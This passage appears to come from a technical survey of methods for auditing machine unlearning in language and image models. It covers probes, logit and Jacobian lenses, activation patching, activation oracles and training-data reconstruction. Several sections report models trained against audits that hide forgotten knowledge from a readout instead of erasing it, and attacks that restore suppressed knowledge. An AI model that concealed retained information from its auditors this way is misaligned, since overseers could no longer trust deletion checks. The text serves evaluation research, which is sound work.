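| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | not reported | 0.002 | – |

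The sum should be the same in every row, because it equals I(Y; B) and the original model doesn't change. Instead it rises from 0.63 to 0.89, and the sums for the Gemma and Qwen models vary by similar amounts. Goel and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so for now the figures are better for ranking methods than for measuring how much information each one removed.

The meaning of the label is a deeper problem. In their worked examples, the texts outside the forget set come from retained authors. The original model was trained on both groups, so its training history did not distinguish them. A probe on that model must have separated them by something else, such as authors' names or subject matter. These are present in the prompt, and any model's activations will reflect them.

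An unlearning method can also create the signal that the probe detects. RMU pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, which should make that text easy to identify. A membership probe could then succeed by detecting this shift, even if the model no longer contains the facts.

The retrained reference's near-zero score is hard to reconcile with the design, though it seems to answer these worries. If the probes were trained and tested on the same authors, they could have recognised the names in the reference model too. If the authors were different, it isn't clear what the probes on the original model had learned. The pattern would make sense if the comparison texts came from authors that neither model had trained on. The original model would then have trained on only one of the two groups, and the reference on neither. The appendices repeat the audit on MUSE and on smaller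 models, but without a retrained reference.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge correlates with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten behaviour. One fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction in its activations associated with refusal. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for the second attack, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 for a standard membership-inference score. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something relevant. However, the paper describes the same numbers as regression coefficients in one place and correlations in another, and it doesn't give the number of models used to calculate them. The correlations also pool several unlearning methods, so they may mostly reflect that gradient ascent does badly on both residual knowledge and resistance to these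 attacks.

They propose using the probes in deployment, too. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of forget-set membership from the original and unlearned models, a query's risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

The system declines to answer when the risk is high. For a question about the TOFU author Xin Lee Williams, p₁ was 0.92 and p₂ was 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82. Declining risky queries raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 on the Llama model. But computing p₁ requires running the original model on every query, so the company would have to keep the model it had promised to replace.

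### Holding out whole people

Contamination is avoidable if no fact about a test author enters the decoder's training data. An auditor using TOFU could proceed as follows:

1. Train a decoder on questions about some of the retained authors.
2. Test it on other retained authors. If it fails here, its failure on forgotten authors means nothing.
3. Test it on the forgotten authors.
4. Train another decoder on half of the forgotten authors and test it on the other half.
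5. Repeat all of this, with new decoders, on the original model and the retrained reference.

The fourth step is necessary because unlearning may change how the model represents forgotten authors. A decoder trained only on retained authors could miss facts that remain in an altered form.

Invented numbers illustrate how much the split can matter:

| Decoder's training questions | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Residual score |
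|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions about the test authors | 85% | 61% | 58% | 0.11 |
| Questions about different authors | 70% | 22% | 20% | 0.04 |

An auditor who saw only the 61% would probably report a serious leak. The reference shows that nearly all of it comes from the decoder's training and from guessable answers. Holding out whole authors removes most of that, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

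The test is even cleaner when the facts are unrelated. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people and gave each a random birth year, blood type, postcode and nine-digit insurance number, so one person's postcode doesn't help predict another's. But the dataset has four differently worded questions for each fact, and a random split by question would often put the test answer in the decoder's training data. All 16 questions about a person therefore have to stay on the same side of the split.

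Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result, since one of 32 layers may do well by luck. The auditor can choose the layer using data about people who appear in neither the training nor the test set. Dingeto also shuffles the labels many times and takes the best layer in each shuffle, so that the chance baseline is inflated in the same way. Margins of error should come from resampling people rather than individual questions, because 20 questions about one author are not independent tests.

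Membership probes need different comparison texts. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* compares a memorised software licence with an unmemorised paraphrase of the same length and style. The wording still differs, so a probe might distinguish the texts by their words rather than by the model's familiarity with them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks what probes can detect during pretraining, uses controls that would expose this. One probe receives only the words of the prompt, one receives activations from the untrained model, and one receives random numbers in place of activations. If any of them does as well as the probe given the unlearned model's activations, the audit has not detected a trace of the deleted data.

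The same controls would help in interpreting *Suppression is not Deletion*, which tested models that had unlearned outdated programming patterns. Linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage just as well after unlearning as before. If the input code contains the deprecated function's name, a probe could make this distinction without relying on anything the model had learned.

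## Reading forgotten answers without training a decoder

A decoder trained on forget-set answers may learn the facts it is supposed to find. An auditor can avoid this by using tools not fitted to those answers. The simplest one reuses the model's own output layer.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the output layer to an earlier layer's activation instead of the last layer's. For layer ℓ it computes

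softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where h_ℓ is the activation, norm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the matrix that produces a score for every token. Suppose an auditor asks an unlearned model where Ines Falk was born. If "Tromsø" ranks near the top at layer 20 but not at the last layer, the later layers have probably suppressed an answer that the earlier ones had computed.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the logit lens to look for deleted facts. They took 587 facts with one-token answers that the language model GPT-J answered correctly, and deleted them one at a time with ROME, a method that edits a weight matrix in a single layer. The edit made the model produce the word "dummy" instead of the answer. They then took as candidates the 20 tokens whose probability rose or fell most from one middle layer to the next. The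 deleted answer was among the candidates for 38% of the facts. When they allowed only one candidate, it was the deleted answer for 18% of the facts.

Patil and colleagues allow 20 guesses because an attacker can often try several answers, as with passwords, and a phone number that appears in a list of ten is hardly private. But 20 guesses make success easy when there are few plausible answers. If a model retained only the information that the answer was a European country, a list of 20 countries would often include the right one. The 38% doesn't subtract the score of a model that never learned the fact, so the 18% is better evidence that something remained.

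The logit lens relies on the middle layers and the last layer representing a word in the same way. Unlearning can make these representations differ. Suppose the output layer scores "Tromsø" by the first coordinate of an activation, and layer 20 of the original model produces (3, 0) for the question about Falk. After unlearning, layer 20 produces (0, 3), and a later layer swaps the two coordinates. The logit lens now gives "Tromsø" a score of zero at layer 20, although the activation contains as much information as before.

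### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates what the later layers would do to an activation before applying the output layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to each coordinate of an activation changes each coordinate of a final-layer activation. The lens averages these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{L,p′} / ∂h_{ℓ,p},

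where L is the final layer, p is a token position and p′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a collection of ordinary texts. The readout is then

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the two-coordinate example, J_ℓ would be the matrix that swaps the coordinates. It turns (0, 3) back into (3, 0), and "Tromsø" gets a high score again. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

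*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to test whether models recognise dangerous requests, averages J_ℓ over 100 prompts. It cautions that the readout shows what the model could put into words later and does not predict the next token, which suits an audit of unlearning. Because J_ℓ is averaged over ordinary text, a mechanism that suppresses answers only on forget-set questions should barely affect it, so the lens may bypass that mechanism.

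Averaging also has a cost. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. For a direction v of length 1 in activation space, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is, ρ_τ across later token positions and ρ_c across texts. If moving along v raises the score of "Tromsø" by 1 in half of the texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens misses v, even though v changes the score in every text.

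Ostrow and colleagues also prove that how strongly the lens responds to a direction doesn't determine how much the activations vary along it. The lens can therefore miss a large part of what an activation contains. Facts about one obscure author might affect the output only in texts about that author, so an answer's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

### Patching activations into the original model

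Activation patching doesn't translate activations into words at all. The auditor copies an activation from one model into another while the second model is running, and observes how its predictions change. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use this to compute the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). For each forgotten answer:

1. Run the original model on the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it gives to each answer token.
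2. At one layer, replace its activations with those of the retrained reference, at the positions that predict the answer. Record the average drop in log-probability, Δ_ref.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ_unl.
4. Repeat for every layer, and keep the layers where Δ_ref is above 0.05. At the others, the reference's activations work nearly as well as the original's, so there is nothing specific to the forget set to measure.

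The erased share at a layer is Δ_unl / Δ_ref, limited to between 0 and 1. UDS averages these shares, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ_ref. Suppose the original model gives "Tromsø" a log-probability of −0.1. With the reference's activation at layer 11, this falls to −2.1, and with the unlearned model's activation, it falls to −0.6. Δ_ref is therefore 2.0 and Δ_unl is 0.5, so the erased share at that layer is 0.25.

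Lee and colleagues give an example in which the logit lens is badly wrong. They tested a model unlearned with IdkDPO, which trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The forgotten answer was the genre "historical fiction":

| Layer | Erased share by logit lens | Erased share by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
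| 15 (last) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall score | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The original model's remaining layers could still recover the answer from activations where applying its output layer directly failed. A shift in geometry would produce this result.

On average, though, the logit lens does fairly well. Lee and colleagues took 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and measured how often each score correctly ranks a random pair, one from each group. UDS did so 97.1% of the time, the logit lens 92.7%, and the best output-based score 94.7%. A UDS cutoff of 0.77 best separated the two groups. UDS also rises roughly in proportion to the share of the forget set left out of training. One-billion-parameter models trained without 10%, 50% and all of the forgotten authors scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

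The UDS can show on which types of question an unlearning method fails. The IdkNLL method fine-tunes a model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know". One model trained this way had a UDS of 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

A low UDS doesn't prove that the activation contains the answer. The original model's later layers still store the fact, so an activation that merely identifies Ines Falk might be enough for them to supply her birthplace. Comparing with the reference only partly corrects for this. The reference never trained on Falk's biography, so its activation may not identify her in a form that the original model's later layers can use, while the unlearned model's activation still does. In that case, training on the biography has left a trace, but the trace may be Falk's identity rather than the answer "Tromsø".

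The auditor also needs all three models. Without a retrained reference, the auditor can skip step 2 and average Δ_unl over all layers. On 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking as UDS, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the auditor then has no fixed point to compare a single model's score with. UDS is also capped at 1, so it can't detect a model whose activations have moved further from the original's than the reference's have.

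### An audit of 398 unlearned models

*Measure, Don't Optimize*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, turns the Jacobian lens into a score called J-Access and applies it to 398 public models that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors. The audit works as follows:

1. Ask questions that point to a forgotten author without containing the target words.
2. Discard any question on which the model outputs a target word, since an ordinary test would catch that.
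3. Apply the Jacobian lens to a band of middle and late layers.
4. Count a hit if a token from the target words ranks among the top 10 at any of the tested layers and positions.

The main version uses the author's name as the target words, so it measures whether the model still links a description to the author, not whether it retains facts such as the author's birthplace. A second version also targets important words from the answers.

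J-Access puts the hit rate on the same scale as the residual score, with the retrained reference at 0 and the original model at 1:

| Method | Models above the reference | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
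| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| All | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

AltPO trains the model to prefer invented alternative answers. UNDIAL lowers the score of the forgotten answer in the original model's output and trains a copy to match the result. The overall median was 0.69, so the typical model had closed only 31% of the gap between the original model and the reference.

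Several controls make it unlikely that the lens itself produced these hits. The lens gave no such signal for comparable authors that the models had never seen, and the results were stable when Song and colleagues recomputed it on the unlearned models. J-Access also had a rank correlation of −0.72 with UDS, a measure that doesn't decode activations into words. The correlation is negative because a higher UDS means more erasure.

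Comparisons between individual models are less reliable. Step 2 removes the questions each model answers openly, so two models' scores may come from quite different questions. Each model's score is still fair in itself, because Song and colleagues compute its original and reference rates on the same remaining questions.

### Predicting what comes back

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested whether facts about other forgotten authors returned. They subtracted the recovery rate of the retrained reference after the same fine-tuning. Models with higher J-Access tended to reach half of the original model's answer probability in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70).

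The correlation with the amount recovered was weaker, at 0.35 across all methods and 0.45 within methods. It rose to 0.71 within methods for the version of J-Access that includes answer words, so an auditor interested in facts should probably prefer that version, even though Song and colleagues treat the name version as their main one.

Among models that passed TOFU's forget-quality test, the correlation was only 0.18. A hidden-state audit matters most for these models, because ordinary tests already catch the others. J-Access can help find unlearning runs that are likely to fail, but it is little help in predicting which apparently successful runs will fail.

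J-Access also barely predicted which facts would return. Song and colleagues measured how often a returning fact had a higher score than one that stayed forgotten, where chance is 0.5. The figure for J-Access was 0.504 in the preregistered test and 0.555 in a less strict version. It was 0.548 for the logit lens and 0.582 for the probability the model gave the answer before fine-tuning.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a pathway that many facts share, and that fine-tuning on a few authors restores it. Which other facts then return would depend mostly on the details of the fine-tuning. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it directly. Whatever the explanation, a low J-Access for the model as a whole doesn't show that Ines Falk's biography is gone.

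### Training a model against the audit

If a high J-Access goes with easy recovery, a developer might try to make unlearning more durable by penalising J-Access during training. Song and colleagues tried this with three penalty weights and three random seeds for each. They also measured models that had unlearned deeply or shallowly according to UDS:

| Model | J-Access | UDS | Facts recovered after fine-tuning |
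|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts came back. UDS hardly changed, which suggests that the model moved information to where the lens doesn't detect it instead of deleting it. General performance also fell, from 0.53 to 0.47.

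The table also shows a weakness in J-Access unrelated to the penalty. The model trained without the penalty has a slightly higher J-Access than the shallow GradDiff model, yet it recovered 28.3% of the facts, while the GradDiff model recovered 80.0%. UDS separates these two models clearly.

PARS, the method from Reisizadeh and colleagues that trains a model against decoders, seems to give the opposite result, since they report that it resists relearning better than other methods. But PARS is NPO with an added decoder penalty, so the fairest comparison is with plain NPO:

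| Score after relearning (lower is better) | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU answers | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Verbatim news text | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Answers about the news | 50.1 | 45.3 |

On TOFU, which both studies used, the decoder penalty didn't help. PARS started with a lower score than NPO (13.0 against 18.6) but lost that entire advantage after 75 steps of fine-tuning. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Penalising J-Access made recovery on TOFU worse, penalising decoders left it about the same, and the clear improvement is on news text.

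The two penalties also differ in whether they are fitted to the forget-set text. PARS's objective measures the model against the best decoder for its current activations, which training must find by fitting the decoder to that text. If the model moves an answer to a different direction in activation space, a refitted decoder can still recover it. The Jacobian lens is computed from ordinary text and the model's later layers, so recomputing it at every step does not fit it to the forgotten answer. A model can lower its J-Access by moving the answer to a direction that its later layers ignore, and fine-tuning can then reconnect the answer to those layers.

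This is a plausible explanation, but the studies differ in other ways. PARS penalises the recovery of every token in the forget set, whereas the main version of J-Access searches only for names. Song and colleagues measured recovery on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, while Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned on a small part of the forget set and then tested on the forget set. Isolating the effect of refitting would require training the same model twice, once against a fixed decoder and once against a refitted one.

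Patil and colleagues had already trained models to resist the logit lens in 2023. One defence kept the deleted answer out of the top-ranked tokens at the chosen layers. This reduced the success rate of an attack that collected top-ranked tokens to 4%, but an attack based on changes between layers still succeeded 20% of the time. A second defence made the lens's probabilities at each layer as even as possible, and it reduced both attacks to about 2%. Neither defence did much against rephrasing the question and sampling several answers, an attack that succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 29% without these defences.

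Training against a readout can also defeat tests that the training didn't target. When Dingeto trained a model to hide which multiple-choice option it recognised, a stronger linear probe and a nonlinear probe that used several layers also failed. But the model answered correctly only 11% of the time, while guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must still have been computing the correct answer in order to avoid it.

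An auditor should therefore ask which tests the provider used in training. A developer who tries such a penalty should reserve other kinds of test, including relearning, for the final check.

### Why the verdicts on RMU and NPO differ

Dingeto's readout does not need a trained decoder either. Ten questions that the model already knows are enough to compute the direction that separates correct from incorrect options. With this readout, RMU and NPO both appear to remove knowledge. J-Access and UDS give different pictures:

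| Test | Original model | Full removal | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto's readout, biology questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| J-Access on TOFU, median model | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| UDS on TOFU, settings with the best benchmark score | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

For Dingeto, "full removal" means the accuracy on questions the model never knew. For the other two tests, it means the retrained reference.

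Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. In Song and colleagues' results, the deep RMU model recovered nothing after fine-tuning, while the shallow one recovered 69.5%. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a higher learning rate raised NPO's UDS from 0.62 to about 0.82, past their cutoff of 0.77. Whether RMU or NPO deletes knowledge therefore depends on the settings used, so an audit has to name the exact model it tested.

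Stronger settings can also remove too much. Dingeto describes the public RMU and NPO models as over-forgetting, so their low scores may partly reflect damage to other knowledge. In Dingeto's own run, which targeted only cybersecurity, the readout fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity questions. It stayed higher on the untargeted subjects but still dropped considerably, from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

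The studies also define removal differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that fine-tuning may restore some of it. Dingeto and Song et al. could therefore both be right about the same model, because a fact may be inaccessible in the deployed model and still return after a few steps of training.

Even the claim about fixed weights may be too generous. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered over half of the lost performance on English forget-set questions by adding a steering vector (a fixed vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour) to the model's activations. The vector came from retained authors rather than forgotten ones, so it could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Random vectors recovered much less. Steering doesn't change any weights, so knowledge that returns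 this way was hidden rather than erased, at least in the spirit of Dingeto's definition.

The readouts also test different abilities. Dingeto's test puts the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it. J-Access tests whether an author's name becomes available from a description. UDS tests whether the original model can continue from the unlearned model's activations. RMU could therefore destroy recognition and still leave a partial trace that the original model can use.

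The subject matter also differs. Dingeto tested hazardous knowledge that models absorb from many documents during pretraining, whereas models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors in one brief round of fine-tuning. None of these differences explains why NPO's median J-Access matches the reference while its UDS stays well below 1. NPO may break the link to an author's name more thoroughly than it removes the answers. Running every readout on the same models and facts would test this.

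### Asking a language model about the activations

A more flexible approach is to train a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. An auditor could ask it, "Where was this author born?" Its training data doesn't have to include any forget-set answers, so this avoids the main problem with custom decoders.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such explainers for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They used about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU hours. They then applied the explainers, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the same models. The paper reports that the explainers recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had added and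 the input text did not contain.

This is close to what an audit of TOFU would need. The explainer learns from a model that was never trained on the fictitious authors, so it cannot have memorised their birthplaces. But nobody appears to have published a test of activation oracles on unlearned models. Unlearning may also shift activations away from the explainer's training data, much as it can make logit lens readings misleading.

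The existing oracles have serious problems even without unlearning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public ones for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to check, and confidently made things up when asked for details. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which is input recovery and would also succeed on the retrained reference.

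An explainer can also give correct answers by guessing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a language model's prompt so that the model describes it. On a dataset of invented people, Patchscopes seemed to recover some of their favourite sports and games. A language model given no activations produced very similar results, probably because some sports and games are common answers.

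Training the explainer on the unlearned model would adapt it better to any shift in the activations, but could also teach it to miss the forgotten content. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles fine-tuned on models that keep a particular word secret can develop blind spots for the hidden concept. An auditor should therefore train the explainer on a model from before unlearning, preferably one that was never trained on the forget set. The auditor can then ask the explainer the same questions about activations from the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference, and again with no activations.

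## Reconstructing forgotten images from classifiers and image generators

An auditor of an image model can search for pictures that the model assigns to a deleted class, that explain the trained weights, or that an image generator can still produce. Each search can return a recognisable picture for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so each needs its own control.

### Inverting a class

Suppose an image classifier has to forget the class "airplane". In class-level model inversion, the auditor starts from an image x of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the classifier more confident that it shows an airplane:

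x ← x − α·∇ₓL(f(x), airplane),

where f is the classifier, L is its loss and α is the step size. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

Searching for an image that maximizes a class score produces a prototype of the class, not a photograph from the training data. In a classifier without hidden layers, for example, the score is w·x, where w contains one weight per pixel, so its gradient is w wherever the search starts. Every step adds more of the same pattern, which training built up from many images. In a face-recognition model, where each class is one person, the prototype may resemble that person, but it can't show whether the weights still encode a particular photograph.

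With deep networks, the prototype may not be recognisable. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) inverted networks including ResNet-18 and got images that looked like random noise, although the networks still assigned them to the target class with high confidence.

### Identifying the deleted class

Zheng and colleagues used that confidence to work out which class a classifier had forgotten:

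1. For every class, run the search from several random images. Penalise large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
2. Keep the image with the lowest classification loss and record the classifier's highest probability for it.
3. Flag any class whose probability is well below the average across classes.

An attacker without the weights can use a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm combines and mutates images and keeps those with the highest scores.

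The researchers tested this on four datasets with ten classes each and five unlearning methods. They measured success as the share of classes judged correctly, and treated 50% as the result of guessing. But an attacker who always answers that no class was forgotten does much better than 50%:

| Attack | One class forgotten | Three classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, with access to weights | 98.45% | 91.22% |
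| Genetic algorithm, with access to outputs only | 77.75% | 75.89% |
| Always answering "not forgotten" | 90% | 70% |

The gradient search clearly works, though on one dataset it gets much worse once more than four classes are missing. The genetic algorithm does worse than the constant answer when one class is missing and only slightly better when three are.

The gradient search identified the deleted class 99.75% of the time in models fully retrained without that one class, which was one of the five unlearning methods. Identifying the deleted class therefore isn't evidence that unlearning failed. It is still a privacy leak, because in a face-recognition model it could reveal who asked for deletion.

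A failed inversion is just as hard to interpret. The search is guided by the output layer's score for "airplane", so changing that layer can make the search fail even if the rest of the network still represents airplanes as before.

### Features without a matching output layer

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning often leaves a classifier in roughly this state. Their explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Each class's features, the activations of the last hidden layer, cluster tightly around their mean. The class means lie as far apart as possible, and each class's output weights point in the same direction as its mean.

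They then assume that these means stay fixed while gradient ascent unlearns class k. They prove that the new output weights for that class are

w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k,

where μ_k is the class mean and γ is between 0 and 1. The weights now point directly away from the features they used to match. An airplane image has the lowest possible cosine similarity with the airplane weights, so a classifier that picks the most similar weights never answers "airplane". Class-level inversion would push an image's features towards −μ_k, away from anything resembling an airplane.

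Gao and colleagues found that updating only the output layer usually matched updating the whole network on ordinary accuracy tests. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a similar problem at larger scale, where unlearning methods either damaged the features generally or changed little beyond the last layer.

To test the features directly, Gao and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe on the full dataset, including the forgotten classes. Their results are below for one class of CIFAR-10 and for 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, with the corresponding residual scores:

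| Model | CIFAR-10 probe accuracy | Residual score | Tiny-ImageNet probe accuracy | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 1 | 66.1% | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 0 | 30.4% | 0 |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 0.91 | 57.8% | 0.77 |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 0.91 | 56.5% | 0.73 |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 0.48 | 61.1% | 0.86 |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | −0.15 | 56.9% | 0.74 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | −0.62 | 54.7% | 0.68 |

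The random-label method trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn restricts the changes to the weights that matter most for that set. UNSIR trains on noise designed to damage the class and then repairs the model on retained data. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Before the new probe, the models from all five methods had accuracy below 1% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and below 10% on the Tiny-ImageNet classes.

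The Tiny-ImageNet results are good evidence that training on the forgotten classes still affects the features. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the reference, which matches Jeon and colleagues' finding that SCRUB performs differently on small and large datasets.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence here too. On one CIFAR-100 class, the retrained reference scored 85.2%, higher than the original model's 75.0%, so the residual score is meaningless for that class. Chance probably contributed to the gap, since each class has only 100 test images.

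Gao and colleagues propose fixing the mismatch by setting each class's output weights equal to its mean feature vector during unlearning. They write that this consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained reference's, but in their results only the UNSIR version does so in all six settings. On the CIFAR-10 class, that version's probe accuracy was 31.2%, far below the reference's 77.4%, which suggests over-unlearning. The SalUn version still correctly classified 78.1% of the forgotten class's images without a probe.

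An auditor could try to get around a changed output layer by searching for an image whose features match μ_k, the mean feature vector for airplanes. But computing μ_k requires airplane images, and the retrained reference also has a mean feature vector for them. The resulting picture could therefore come from the auditor's own examples rather than from information left in the model after unlearning.

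### Recovering training photographs from weights

Verifying the deletion of one photograph requires a method that recovers individual training records. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that needs only the trained weights.

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let Φ(θ; x) be its score for image x. The method applies to homogeneous ReLU networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If such a network fits its training data and training with the logistic loss continues long enough, its weights approach, up to scale, a solution of

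θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θΦ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights are therefore a sum of gradients from the training images. Only images on the margin, those closest to the decision boundary, have λᵢ above zero. The other images drop out of the equation, so this method can't recover them.

The attacker starts with random candidate images x′ᵢ and coefficients λᵢ, and adjusts both to minimise

‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θΦ(θ; x′ᵢ)‖² + Σᵢ max(−λᵢ, 0) + L_prior.

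The second term penalises negative coefficients, and L_prior adds simple knowledge about images, such as the valid range of pixel values. A large network can have more weights than the training set has pixels, which gives the attacker more equations than unknowns. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes.

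According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the original attack recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect images, but attacks of this family work only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple, fully connected networks. Earlier experiments cited in *Data Reconstruction* (2026) found that attacks recover more images, and recover them more accurately, from models trained on fewer images.

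### Checking whether one photograph is gone

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, turned this attack into an audit called UnlearnGuard. After a first round of reconstruction, UnlearnGuard refines each candidate to increase the classifier's confidence in it, while keeping every pixel close to its first-round value. It then compares the candidates with the photograph that the provider should have deleted, using SSIM, which measures similarity in brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The photograph counts as recovered if any candidate's SSIM with it is well above a threshold.

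The auditor tries to reconstruct a photograph from the model before and after unlearning, and counts it as deleted if it was recoverable only before. Xu, Zhu and Zhou tested this on four small image datasets, using full retraining as the unlearning method. The similarity between reconstructions and originals fell sharply for deleted images and stayed high for retained ones. Reconstruction also worked after they removed a random 20% of a model's weights or trained it further on the original data.

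However, few training images qualify for the test. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, about 255 training images had an SSIM above 0.15 with some candidate, or roughly 5% of a training set that apparently contained about 5,000 images. An SSIM of 0.15 is a low threshold, at which a reconstruction only partly resembles the original.

The theory also assumes that the unlearned model's weights satisfy the weight equation for the retained data. Full retraining can produce such weights, but a few steps of gradient ascent generally won't. Reconstruction may then fail even if the weights still encode the forgotten photograph. The auditor should therefore check that retained photographs can still be recovered from the same model.

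Xu, Zhu and Zhou also tested random relabelling on one class of digits. They recovered more images resembling the forgotten digits after relabelling than before, whereas a model retrained without that class yielded dark, jumbled images. This is decent evidence that relabelling left traces, and it is consistent with the high probe accuracy Gao and colleagues found. The extra images may come from the relabelling, which trains the model on the forgotten digits again.

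### Different photographs, same weights

Even a perfect solution to the weight equation need not be the real training data. Consider a linear classifier with score θ·x, trained on the point (1, 2) with label +1 and the point (−1, 2) with label −1. Its gradient with respect to θ is x, and with both coefficients at ½ the equation gives

θ = ½(1, 2) − ½(−1, 2) = (1, 0).

The points (1, 7) and (−1, 7) give exactly the same weights. Nothing in θ says whether the second coordinate was 2 or 7.

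*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that larger networks have a similar ambiguity. In a two-layer ReLU network, an attacker can replace one image with two, moved in opposite directions, as long as both activate the same neurons as the original and stay in its class. The gradient changes linearly with the image while those neurons stay active, so a suitable weighted average of the two new gradients equals the old one. If the training images don't span the whole input space, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones and still lie on the margin.

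Their experiments show that real attacks have this problem. They trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin and started reconstructions at various other distances. All runs fitted the weights about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from the true one. The attack also failed on CIFAR photographs when the researchers added a large constant to every pixel before training. An attacker who knows the normal range of pixel values has a large advantage, but only if the training data used that range.

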